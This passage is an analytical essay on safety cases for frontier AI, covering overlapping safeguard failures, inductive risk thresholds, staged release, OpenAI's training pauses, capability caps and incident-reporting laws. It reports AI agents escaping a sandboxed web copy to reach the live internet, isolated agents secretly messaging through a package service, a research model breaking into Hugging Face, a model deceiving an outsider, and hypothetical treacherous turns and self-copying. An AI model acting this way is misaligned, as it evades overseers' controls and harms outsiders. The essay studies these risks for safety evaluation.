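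Feakins and colleagues find other departures too. In one published template, the claim that a model poses no risk of new kinds of cyberattack rests directly on evidence, with no argument connecting the two. Clymer and colleagues limit their cases to catastrophes, which might mean billions of dollars in damage or thousands of deaths. Feakins and colleagues question this limit using the example of a model that has learned a slightly wrong goal. It would be odd to ignore that goal until it threatened to cause a billion dollars' worth of harm. Safety engineers would record it as a hazard from the start.

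AI researchers could reasonably reply that careful design is weaker evidence in their field. An engineer can calculate how much stronger a thicker bolt will be, but a developer who filters the training data has to test the finished model to find out what difference the filtering made. Arguments for AI safety therefore have to rely more on tests. Developers should still present their design decisions as evidence, though. If a model fails a test of weapons knowledge, a record showing that its training data contained very little on weapons makes it more likely that the model lacks the knowledge and isn't just withholding it.

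Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, raised a different objection in 2025, arguing that safety cases are bad for people's thinking and that developers should focus on gathering and reporting evidence about risk. The worry is understandable, since someone who has to argue that a model is safe will be tempted to stop looking for problems once the argument seems good enough, while the author of a risk report is free to conclude that the risk is high. Feakins and colleagues answer that a proper safety case *is* a way of gathering evidence about risk throughout development, and that Greenblatt's criticism applies to the versions AI researchers have produced. Their answer fairly describes how engineers are supposed to use safety cases, but it doesn't show how often engineers use them that way.

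### OpenAI's version

OpenAI adopted the idea in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, which proposed requiring structured safety documents before the company continues any reinforcement learning run on its most advanced models. This partly answers the complaint about timing, because the requirement applies during training as well as before release. OpenAI called full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and acknowledged that it would be hard to make them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power, since each new level of capability brings new complexity.

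In *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, the Chinese journalist 卜 describes how the process is meant to work. After the training team writes its safety case, someone from another team looks for flaws in it, estimates the risk independently, and writes a dissenting report. The training team must respond to the report before senior leaders, including the head of safety and the chief scientist, review the case. Any one of these leaders can veto the run. If someone later finds a problem that might invalidate the case, the company must begin a prepared plan to pause all affected runs. Training also stops automatically if nobody acknowledges a high-priority safety alert in time.

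OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November, reports that the company has introduced safety cases and describes several layers of protection around its models. One reason for the layers was a July incident involving Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident*, the incident showed that isolated computing environments alone could not contain highly capable models. A safety case that relied only on isolation would have been wrong, however well presented.

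The dissenting report is a promising answer to Greenblatt's worry because it assigns someone to find faults. But the dissenter, the reviewers and the training team all work for the same company. The process is only a few months old and has almost no track record, so the best evidence for it would have to come from the record of safety cases elsewhere.

### Nimrod and the record of safety cases

Safety cases have a long track record. Feakins and colleagues say they were formally introduced in 1965, in Britain's nuclear industry. Britain extended them to offshore oil and gas in 1992, four years after an explosion and fire on the Piper Alpha platform killed 167 people. Clymer and colleagues mention that six British industries use them. But this shows only that safety cases are popular, which doesn't justify them any more than it justified red teaming.

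The best-known failure of a safety case involved the Nimrod, a British military patrol aircraft. On 2 September 2006, Nimrod XV230 caught fire over Afghanistan shortly after refuelling in mid-air, and all 14 people on board died. Fuel had probably leaked onto a very hot pipe. Only the year before, the Ministry of Defence and its contractors had finished a safety case meant to find such dangers in the aircraft.

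Charles Haddon-Cave, a lawyer who led an independent review of the accident, reported in 2009 that the safety case was "riddled with errors" and "missed the key dangers". BAE Systems, the company that did most of the work, had left about 40% of the hazards open and another 30% unclassified. Haddon-Cave also found that QinetiQ, the independent adviser, approved the work without reading BAE's reports. He blamed much of this on a widespread assumption that the Nimrod was safe anyway because it had flown successfully for 30 years, which led people to treat the safety case as paperwork.

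So a good track record helped to cause the failure. The record was also a worse guide than it seemed, because the early years of safe flying came before the aircraft's design changed. Engineers added more hot pipework in about 1979 and permanent equipment for mid-air refuelling in about 1989, and Haddon-Cave found that both contributed to the danger.

Haddon-Cave wanted to keep safety cases but make them shorter and focus them on what could go wrong, and he suggested renaming them "risk cases". Clymer and colleagues recommend that assessors review risk cases alongside safety cases, as if putting the AI on trial. Feakins and colleagues object that risk cases were meant to replace safety cases, not accompany them, and that the Ministry of Defence considered and rejected them. But the ministry's decision isn't evidence about which works better, and after Nimrod, having someone argue that a system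 is unsafe seems a sensible precaution.

One accident doesn't show that safety cases usually fail, so it would be more useful to compare industries with and without them. The American commission on the Deepwater Horizon oil spill reported in 2011 that, between 2004 and 2009, the death rate per hour worked offshore was more than four times as high in US waters as in European waters, although many of the same companies worked in both. Britain required safety cases, while American regulators relied mainly on detailed rules. This suggests that safety cases may help, but Norway and other European countries had their own systems, and the regions also differed in their inspectors, unions and working practices. Airliners, however, have an excellent safety record even though regulators approve their software mainly by checking it against a standard list of objectives, without requiring a safety case.

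Laudan's rule therefore gives safety cases little support, because hardly anyone has compared them properly with their rivals. In 2017 two NASA researchers, Patrick Graydon and Michael Holloway, reviewed proposals for calculating how much confidence to place in a safety argument. Most proponents had only presented an example in which their calculation gave a plausible answer. Graydon and Holloway constructed other examples in which the same calculations gave implausible answers.

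There is still a decent argument for safety cases that doesn't depend on a track record. Like the first blind trials, they offer a plausible way to prevent a known kind of error, since writing out the steps of an argument makes gaps easier to see. But unlike blinding, which works whatever the investigator hopes to find, a safety case works only if the people who write and review it are willing to discover that the system is dangerous. The engineer Nancy Leveson has long warned that people who set out to show that a system is safe tend to look for evidence that it is.

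### Several safeguards that might fail together

Most safety cases for AI will have to combine several weak arguments and safeguards, because no single one is good enough. Adding safeguards makes a case stronger if each would prevent an accident on its own, provided that they don't all fail at once. But each additional claim that the conclusion requires makes the case weaker. If a conclusion requires three independent claims that are each 90% likely to be true, it is only 73% likely.

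Take two safeguards that each fail 10% of the time. The chance that both fail on the same occasion is

(10% × 10%) + c,

where c is the covariance of their failures. It is zero if the failures are independent, so both fail 1% of the time. If they always fail together, c is 9% and the second safeguard adds nothing. If each always works when the other fails, c is −1% and they never fail together, which is even better than independence.

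Dung and Mai give the example of ten safety techniques that each fail 10% of the time. If the failures are independent, all ten fail together once in 10 billion occasions. If the failures coincide perfectly, the figure is still 10%. The truth will usually lie in between, and even a little overlap makes a huge difference. In the middle column of this table, 1% of situations defeat every safeguard, and failures are otherwise independent:

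| Number of safeguards, each failing 10% of the time | All fail, if independent | All fail, if 1% of situations defeat every safeguard | All fail, if failures always coincide |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| 2 | 1% | 1.8% | 10% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 1.1% | 10% |
| 10 | 1 in 10 billion | 1.0% | 10% |

After the second or third safeguard, adding more of the same kind is nearly pointless, so the developer should try to find out what the 1% of situations have in common. The coding agent's case has the same problem, because it depended on the monitor stopping 95% of the attempts that passed the gateway. If whatever gets an attempt past the gateway also gets it past the monitor, the chance of a leak rises from about one in 200 to about one in ten.

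Programs written by separate teams don't necessarily fail independently. In 1986 John Knight and Leveson published an experiment in which students at two universities wrote 27 versions of the same program without working together. Each version went through a million tests. Most were very reliable, but on 1,255 of the tests at least two versions failed, far more than expected if the versions failed independently. Some parts of the problem were harder than others, and different students went wrong in the same places.

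Dung and Mai tried to work out how much the failures of AI training methods overlap. They examined seven techniques and asked whether each might fail under seven conditions:

- developers are unwilling to pay what safety costs
- AI becomes extremely capable or improves in sudden jumps
- models become deceptive early in training
- AI systems collude with one another
- something triggers emergent misalignment
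- judging an answer is about as hard as producing it
- models generalise from their safety training in dangerous ways

Human feedback might fail under five of these conditions, all except cost and collusion. Training on written principles might fail under the same five and also under collusion, because one AI judges another. Weak-to-strong training, in which a weaker supervisor trains a more capable model, might fail under the same six. Any one of the five shared conditions could defeat all three methods, so a developer who used them together would have less protection than three layers seem to offer. The three methods are also among the cheapest and the easiest to add to current training.

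AI debate and representation engineering, which directly changes a model's internal activity, are a more promising pair. Dung and Mai argue that, of the two, only debate can cope with early deception, and only representation engineering can cope with collusion and emergent misalignment. Dangerous generalisation is the only condition that clearly threatens both. They call for much more research on combining the two methods.

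That seems worthwhile, but the pair offers less protection than it appears to. Under most of the conditions, one of the two has already failed, so the developer depends entirely on the other. If models become deceptive early, for instance, only debate is left, and Dung and Mai know of no highly capable general system trained that way.

The analysis is also rough, as Dung and Mai acknowledge. They reached their verdicts by reasoning about each technique rather than counting failures, and the verdicts aren't always consistent. In their table, they rate iterated amplification, in which a person divides hard tasks among weaker AIs, as not prone to deception or collusion, but in the text they write that it may be prone to both.

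Developers can measure some of this overlap by running different safeguards on the same failures. Anthropic's review of three of its 2026 incidents did this on a very small scale. The anti-hacking filters would have blocked the one incident that the reasoning monitor missed, so those two safeguards don't always fail together. By planting a few hundred failures of different kinds, a laboratory could estimate c for each pair of safeguards, though only for the kinds it had thought to plant.

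## Deciding what to release before the record is long enough

A safety case sets out the evidence that a system is safe, but someone still has to decide whether the evidence is enough. The laboratory with the coding agent would accept at most a one-in-1,000 chance of a leak. It chose that limit rather than deriving it from test results, presumably by considering how bad a leak would be.

### How strong is "strong enough"

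The philosopher Richard Rudner thought that scientists make this kind of choice whenever they accept a hypothesis. *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* (Rudner, 1953) argues that no evidence completely verifies a hypothesis, so a scientist who accepts one has decided that the evidence is strong enough, and this decision depends on how serious a mistake would be. We should want much better evidence that a drug doesn't contain a lethal amount of poison than that a batch of belt buckles has no defects. Rudner also thought it would be instructive to know how sure the Manhattan Project's scientists had wanted to be that they would not start an uncontrollable reaction.

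Philosophers call the danger of accepting a false hypothesis or rejecting a true one *inductive risk*. Heather Douglas revived the argument from inductive risk in the 2000s. *Inductive Risk* quotes a passage in which she says scientists should weigh the social and ethical consequences of error and "set burdens of proof accordingly".

We can work out how heavy the burden should be in a simple case. Suppose that a model's safety depends on one method. Releasing the model brings a benefit B if the method works and a loss L if it fails, and not releasing it brings neither. If the laboratory has confidence c that the method works, releasing the model brings on average

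cB − (1 − c)L.

This is positive only if

c > L / (L + B).

If the loss from an unsafe release would be as large as the benefit from a safe one, the laboratory needs to be more than 50% confident that the release is safe. If the loss would be 100 times as large, the laboratory needs about 99% confidence, and if it would be 10,000 times as large, about 99.99%.

A short record rarely comes close to these figures. Under the rule of succession, if a method has worked on all five models so far, the probability that it will work on the sixth is 86%, which justifies release only if the loss L from failure is less than six times the benefit B from success. In general, n successes without a failure justify release only if L is less than (n + 1)B. If L = 10,000B, the method would have to work on 10,000 models in a row.

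B, the benefit of releasing now, is also smaller than it looks, because a laboratory that waits can usually release the model later. If a model will be useful for two years, and three more months of testing would show for certain whether the method works, releasing it now gains only three months of use, an eighth of the total benefit. If the loss would be 1,000 times the total benefit, counting only that eighth raises the confidence needed for release from 99.9% to nearly 99.99%.

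### Whether values should settle what people know

Many philosophers dislike Rudner's conclusion. If what counts as established depends partly on values, a company that badly wants to release a model could call it safe on weak evidence. Richard Jeffrey argued in the 1950s that scientists don't need to accept or reject hypotheses. They can report how probable each one is and let other people decide what to do. A 99% chance that a model is honest might be plenty for translating menus but far too little for running a power grid, so no single standard of "strong enough" would suit both. Isaac Levi similarly separated deciding what to believe from deciding how to act, and thought only the second requires value judgments.

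Rudner had already answered the first point by arguing that someone who reports a probability of 99% has accepted the hypothesis that 99% is the right figure, and so had to judge that the evidence for it was good enough. People who produce such figures do face this problem. When Barak and colleagues read the apparent failures on their sandbagging test, most were borderline. If graders give the model the benefit of the doubt in such cases, a laboratory is more likely to release a dishonest model but less likely to hold back an honest one.

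Douglas addresses the worry about the company by limiting the role of values. They can help decide how much evidence to require, but they can't replace evidence. A developer may accept 95% confidence because a mistake would do little harm, but it may not treat the expected profit from a release as evidence that the model is safe.

The dispute matters less for releases than it seems, because approving a release is an action, and Jeffrey and Levi both allow values to guide actions. Jeffrey's division of labour is still good practice, because if testers report a probability and explain how they graded the doubtful cases, someone with a different view of the stakes can apply a different threshold.

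### Where the formula stops working

As L grows, the threshold approaches 100%. If the loss has no upper limit, no amount of evidence is enough to justify release. But waiting might also carry a small chance of the same loss, for instance if a less careful rival releases its model first. Both options then have an unlimited expected loss, and the formula can't rank them. One alternative is to limit the acceptable chance of catastrophe, as Clymer and colleagues did at 0.1%, and compare benefits only among the options below that limit. The formula can't be used to set the limit.

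It also gives the wrong answer to a developer that leaves out other people's losses. If L is 10,000B but the developer counts only its own share, a hundredth of L, it will set the threshold at 99% instead of 99.99% and accept a chance of failure about 100 times too high.

Even with the right L and B, probably no one can tell 99.9% confidence from 99.99%, though the chance of failure is ten times higher at 99.9%.

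### Releasing a model in stages

If a laboratory can't raise its confidence to the threshold, it can try to lower the threshold by releasing the model to a few people first. Having fewer users doesn't lower the threshold by itself, because the threshold depends only on the ratio between the benefit and the loss. With a hundredth of the users, both might shrink a hundredfold.

A small release can reduce the loss from a failure much more than it reduces the benefit, because staff may be able to notice the failure and stop it before it spreads. It also provides evidence about whether to release more widely, and that evidence can be worth far more than the direct benefit to the first few users.

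Suppose that a failure after full release would cost 10,000B, but a failure in a pilot would cost only B, because staff would stop it in time. The laboratory plans to release the model in full if nothing goes wrong in the pilot and to abandon it otherwise. If a faulty method always fails visibly in the pilot, the most the laboratory can lose is B, so the plan is worthwhile at just over 50% confidence. The figure rises steeply if the pilot can miss the fault:

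| Chance that the pilot misses a faulty method | Confidence needed before starting |
|---|---|
| 0% | 50% |
| 1% | 99.0% |
| 10% | 99.9% |
| 100% | 99.99% |

A pilot that misses one faulty method in 100 is too weak to justify going straight to full release, unless the laboratory was already very confident in the method. Otherwise, the laboratory would do better to add more stages between the two.

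### How each safe period supports a larger one

Peter Bishop, Andrey Povyakalo and Lorenzo Strigini worked out the mathematics of releasing driverless cars in such stages, and called the process *confidence bootstrapping*. As Salako and Muhammad summarise it, conservative Bayesian inference gives a lower limit on the chance of getting through a given future period without a failure. Exposure starts small to contain the risk. Each period without a failure then raises this lower limit for another period of the same length, or supports a longer one.

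The process needs some confidence to start from. Take a laboratory that is 90% sure that its new agent will never cause serious harm, and claims nothing about how often it would do so otherwise. The worst cases are then:

| Tasks completed without serious harm | Chance of serious harm in the next 100 tasks | Chance of serious harm in as many tasks again |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | – |
| 100 | 2.6% | 2.6% |
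| 1,000 | 0.37% | 2.6% |
| 10,000 | 0.04% | 2.6% |

The risk in the next 100 tasks falls quickly as the record grows, but a laboratory that doubles its total number of tasks at each stage faces a risk of up to 2.6% every time. By the threshold formula, that is acceptable only if the loss at that stage would be less than about 37 times the benefit. If each stage adds only a tenth to the total so far, the risk per stage is 0.37% and the laboratory can tolerate a loss of up to about 270 times the benefit. This takes longer, because growing a thousandfold requires 73 stages instead of ten.

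Over the whole programme, the chance of at least one serious failure can still be as high as 10%, the laboratory's initial doubt. Releasing the agent slowly doesn't reduce that chance, but it does reduce how much is at stake when a failure comes, because a flaw that causes frequent failures will probably show up while only a few copies are running.

Limiting the agent to 100 tasks doesn't help if an early failure is irreversible, such as the agent copying itself to a computer outside the laboratory's control on its third task. Developers who publish a model's weights are in a similar position from the first day, because they can't recall the copies that people have downloaded.

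The calculation also assumes that a flawed agent is as likely to fail on an early task as on a late one. A model waiting to make a treacherous turn would complete all 10,000 tasks safely, so the risk in the last and largest stage would still be 10%.

Even a model with no bad intentions can behave well only on a small scale, because some failures require many copies. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news report, describes an OpenAI test from July 2026 in which the agents were supposed to be isolated from one another. They left messages for one another by writing files to an internal service for managing software packages, a behavior that a pilot with one agent could not have revealed.

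A falling number of near misses isn't enough to justify the next stage of release. Zhao and colleagues discuss how often human drivers have to take over from a self-driving car, and conclude that the trend in that rate is useful for planning but doesn't support claims about safety.

### OpenAI's reviews and its autumn pause

OpenAI divides a model's life into research, use by its own staff, and release to outsiders. A safety review must approve both the model and its safeguards before each move. During research, the company relies mainly on isolation and monitoring, because it thinks developers can't yet depend on alignment alone to prevent harm. When staff start using the model for real work, it gains access to the internet, the company's Slack messages and its source code, which OpenAI calls a major change in risk. Before release, the company runs more tests, brings in outside testers for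 its most capable models, and reviews the warnings from its monitors during staff use.

That last step resembles bootstrapping, since the record from one stage informs the next. But the first stage isn't small. Researchers use models that haven't finished their safety training, sometimes in larger groups than any customer would use. For example, OpenAI set 10,000 agents to work on the Navier–Stokes problem, a question about the equations of fluid flow. The safety of this stage therefore depends on how well the barriers work.

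On 20 September 2026, an OpenAI agent in training was supposed to search a stored copy of the web, but it found a gap in the filtering and sent questions to a chatbot on the real internet. Monitors flagged this within 15 minutes and a person began checking three minutes later, but it took two and a half hours to stop the run. IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026) quotes the company's explanation that its safety case had assumed the model could not reach the live internet. Because that assumption was false, OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models until 1 October and added blocks at two independent layers. Condon's *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (2026) reports that this was the company's second halt in three months. OpenAI expects to need more halts.

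OpenAI can now stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order. This lowers L even if the model itself is no safer, because a misbehaving agent can do less in 35 seconds than in two and a half hours.

The pause is good evidence that OpenAI will act when an assumption in a safety case fails. It is weaker evidence of what the company would do after a release, since withdrawing a product that millions of people depend on would be much harder than halting a training run.

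OpenAI also sets stricter requirements when the possible harm is greater, as Rudner would have wanted. Under its *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI doesn't release a model with a "High" level of dangerous capability until safeguards sufficiently reduce the risk. At the "Critical" level, it requires such safeguards during development too. OpenAI first placed a model at the Critical level in *Path to Astra*, published in September 2026. With the right tools, Astra could find unknown security flaws and exploit them across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step.

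At OpenAI, an internal group recommends safeguards, the company's leaders approve or reject the recommendations, and a board committee oversees the decisions. So the people who judge whether the evidence is enough work for or oversee a company that gains from the release, while outsiders would bear much of any loss.

Anthropic did not follow OpenAI's first halt. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that Anthropic argued its guardrails already prevented the behaviour that might make such a pause necessary. Outsiders could hardly check this claim, and Anthropic's count of its own incidents changed repeatedly that summer. Both companies also release some models to selected partners first.

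### Limits on capability

On 30 November 2026 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, proposed that AI developers agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. According to *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026), a developer would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before passing each limit, and the limits could loosen as safety methods improved. Altman and Brockman wrote that they would rather never build superintelligence than surrender human control of the future. This position treats losing control as a loss that no benefit can outweigh. The threshold formula can't handle such a loss, so a fixed limit is a reasonable substitute.

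Altman and Brockman suggest measuring capability by perplexity, a score for how well a model predicts text that is equivalent to pretraining loss. They say the first limit should depend on whether people can still monitor what models do. Constantin points out that they don't say where that limit should be, who would check that developers complied, or what would happen to a developer that didn't. They do argue that the rules have to be shared so that cautious developers don't fall behind, and say that OpenAI's September pause came at "a real competitive cost".

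Kaplan replied for Anthropic on 4 December by publishing the company's loss curve and offering to work on shared measures. But he doubts that loss is a good basis for a limit. It misses much of what makes models capable, developers could easily game it, and capping it would push them towards more reinforcement learning.

Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve* gives a rough estimate of how much progress a cap would miss. At a fixed perplexity, open models' capability scores rose 52% as fast as those of the best open models (95% interval 35% to 75%). At that rate, two years under a cap would produce roughly as much progress as one year without it. Ivanov isn't sure that the result applies to private models or to a world with a cap. Developers under a cap would have good reason to put more effort into other improvements, so the true figure could well be higher.

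A cap would therefore slow the growth in possible losses but not stop it, which makes the safeguards more important than the size of the cap. Developers could test whether they can still monitor a model by planting misbehaviour and measuring what share of it their monitors catch. Someone would still have to decide what share is enough, and Rudner's argument applies to that decision too.

### Incident reports and audits

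A developer deciding alone what to release knows mainly about its own failures. Three American states have passed laws that should make more of the record available to others. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and to report a critical safety incident to the state within 15 days. New York's RAISE Act allows only 72 hours. It takes effect on 1 January 2027 and covers developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). Illinois is the first state to require annual independent audits of large developers, starting in 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

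SB 53 limits how useful the reports are by defining a critical safety incident narrowly. Apart from catastrophes, it covers stolen weights or loss of control only if someone dies or is injured. It covers deception only if a model uses it to get around its own developer's controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. Mythos 5's attack on the open-source project probably wouldn't count, because nobody was hurt and the model deceived a stranger, not Anthropic. Near misses like this one are the least harmful way to learn about failures, but the law doesn't require developers to report most of them.

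OpenAI's disclosure policy is broader. The company investigates any breach of its safeguards, whether or not it did harm, and any employee can propose an incident for publication. But OpenAI ultimately decides what to publish.

Incident counts also need a denominator. If one developer reports ten incidents and another reports two, the first may be less safe, or it may have more users and better monitors. An auditor can estimate how many incidents a developer missed by searching the same transcripts independently. Suppose the developer has found 40 incidents, and the auditor finds 30, of which 20 were already on the developer's list. The developer apparently finds about two thirds of incidents, so the true total is probably about 60. Ecologists estimate animal populations the same way, by marking some animals and counting how many marked ones turn up in a second catch. The estimate will be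 too low if the developer and the auditor tend to miss the same incidents, for instance because some models hide their misconduct well.

Some of this may happen before the Illinois law requires it. Anthropic says in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* that it plans to have evaluators from several outside organisations work inside the company, with access comparable to that of its own risk assessors, to verify its safety practices and report incidents.

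### Waiting for evidence or getting it from use

When the possible loss is very large, the threshold formula favors waiting for better evidence. Waiting usually means losing only the benefits of release during the delay, and researchers can use the time to improve audits and interpretability tools and test them on known flaws. If developers also delay building the next model, the evidence they already have stays relevant for longer. Condon reports that the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic have called for a slowdown, although President Trump said that the United States would not be "putting on brakes" while it led China.

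The other side holds that much of the valuable evidence about a model comes only from use. No test covers everything that millions of people will ask of a model, and a model that recognises tests may show its normal behaviour only in real work. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* urges governments to set safeguards now, learn from experience and strengthen the rules as AI improves. Delay can also cause harm. OpenAI describes a brief "defender's window" in which people who protect computer systems can use AI to fix flaws before attackers have the same abilities.

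The incidents of 2026 complicate the arguments on both sides. Most of the serious ones happened during research or testing, so developers learned a great deal from failures outside ordinary use. But a developer that holds back a release may still expose outsiders to the model. In July, an OpenAI research model that the company never planned to release broke into Hugging Face's systems.

The value of waiting depends largely on what the developer does with the time. OpenAI used an 11-day pause in September to find out why a barrier had failed and to strengthen it. A developer that spent 11 days repeating tests its model could already recognise as tests would have learned almost nothing.
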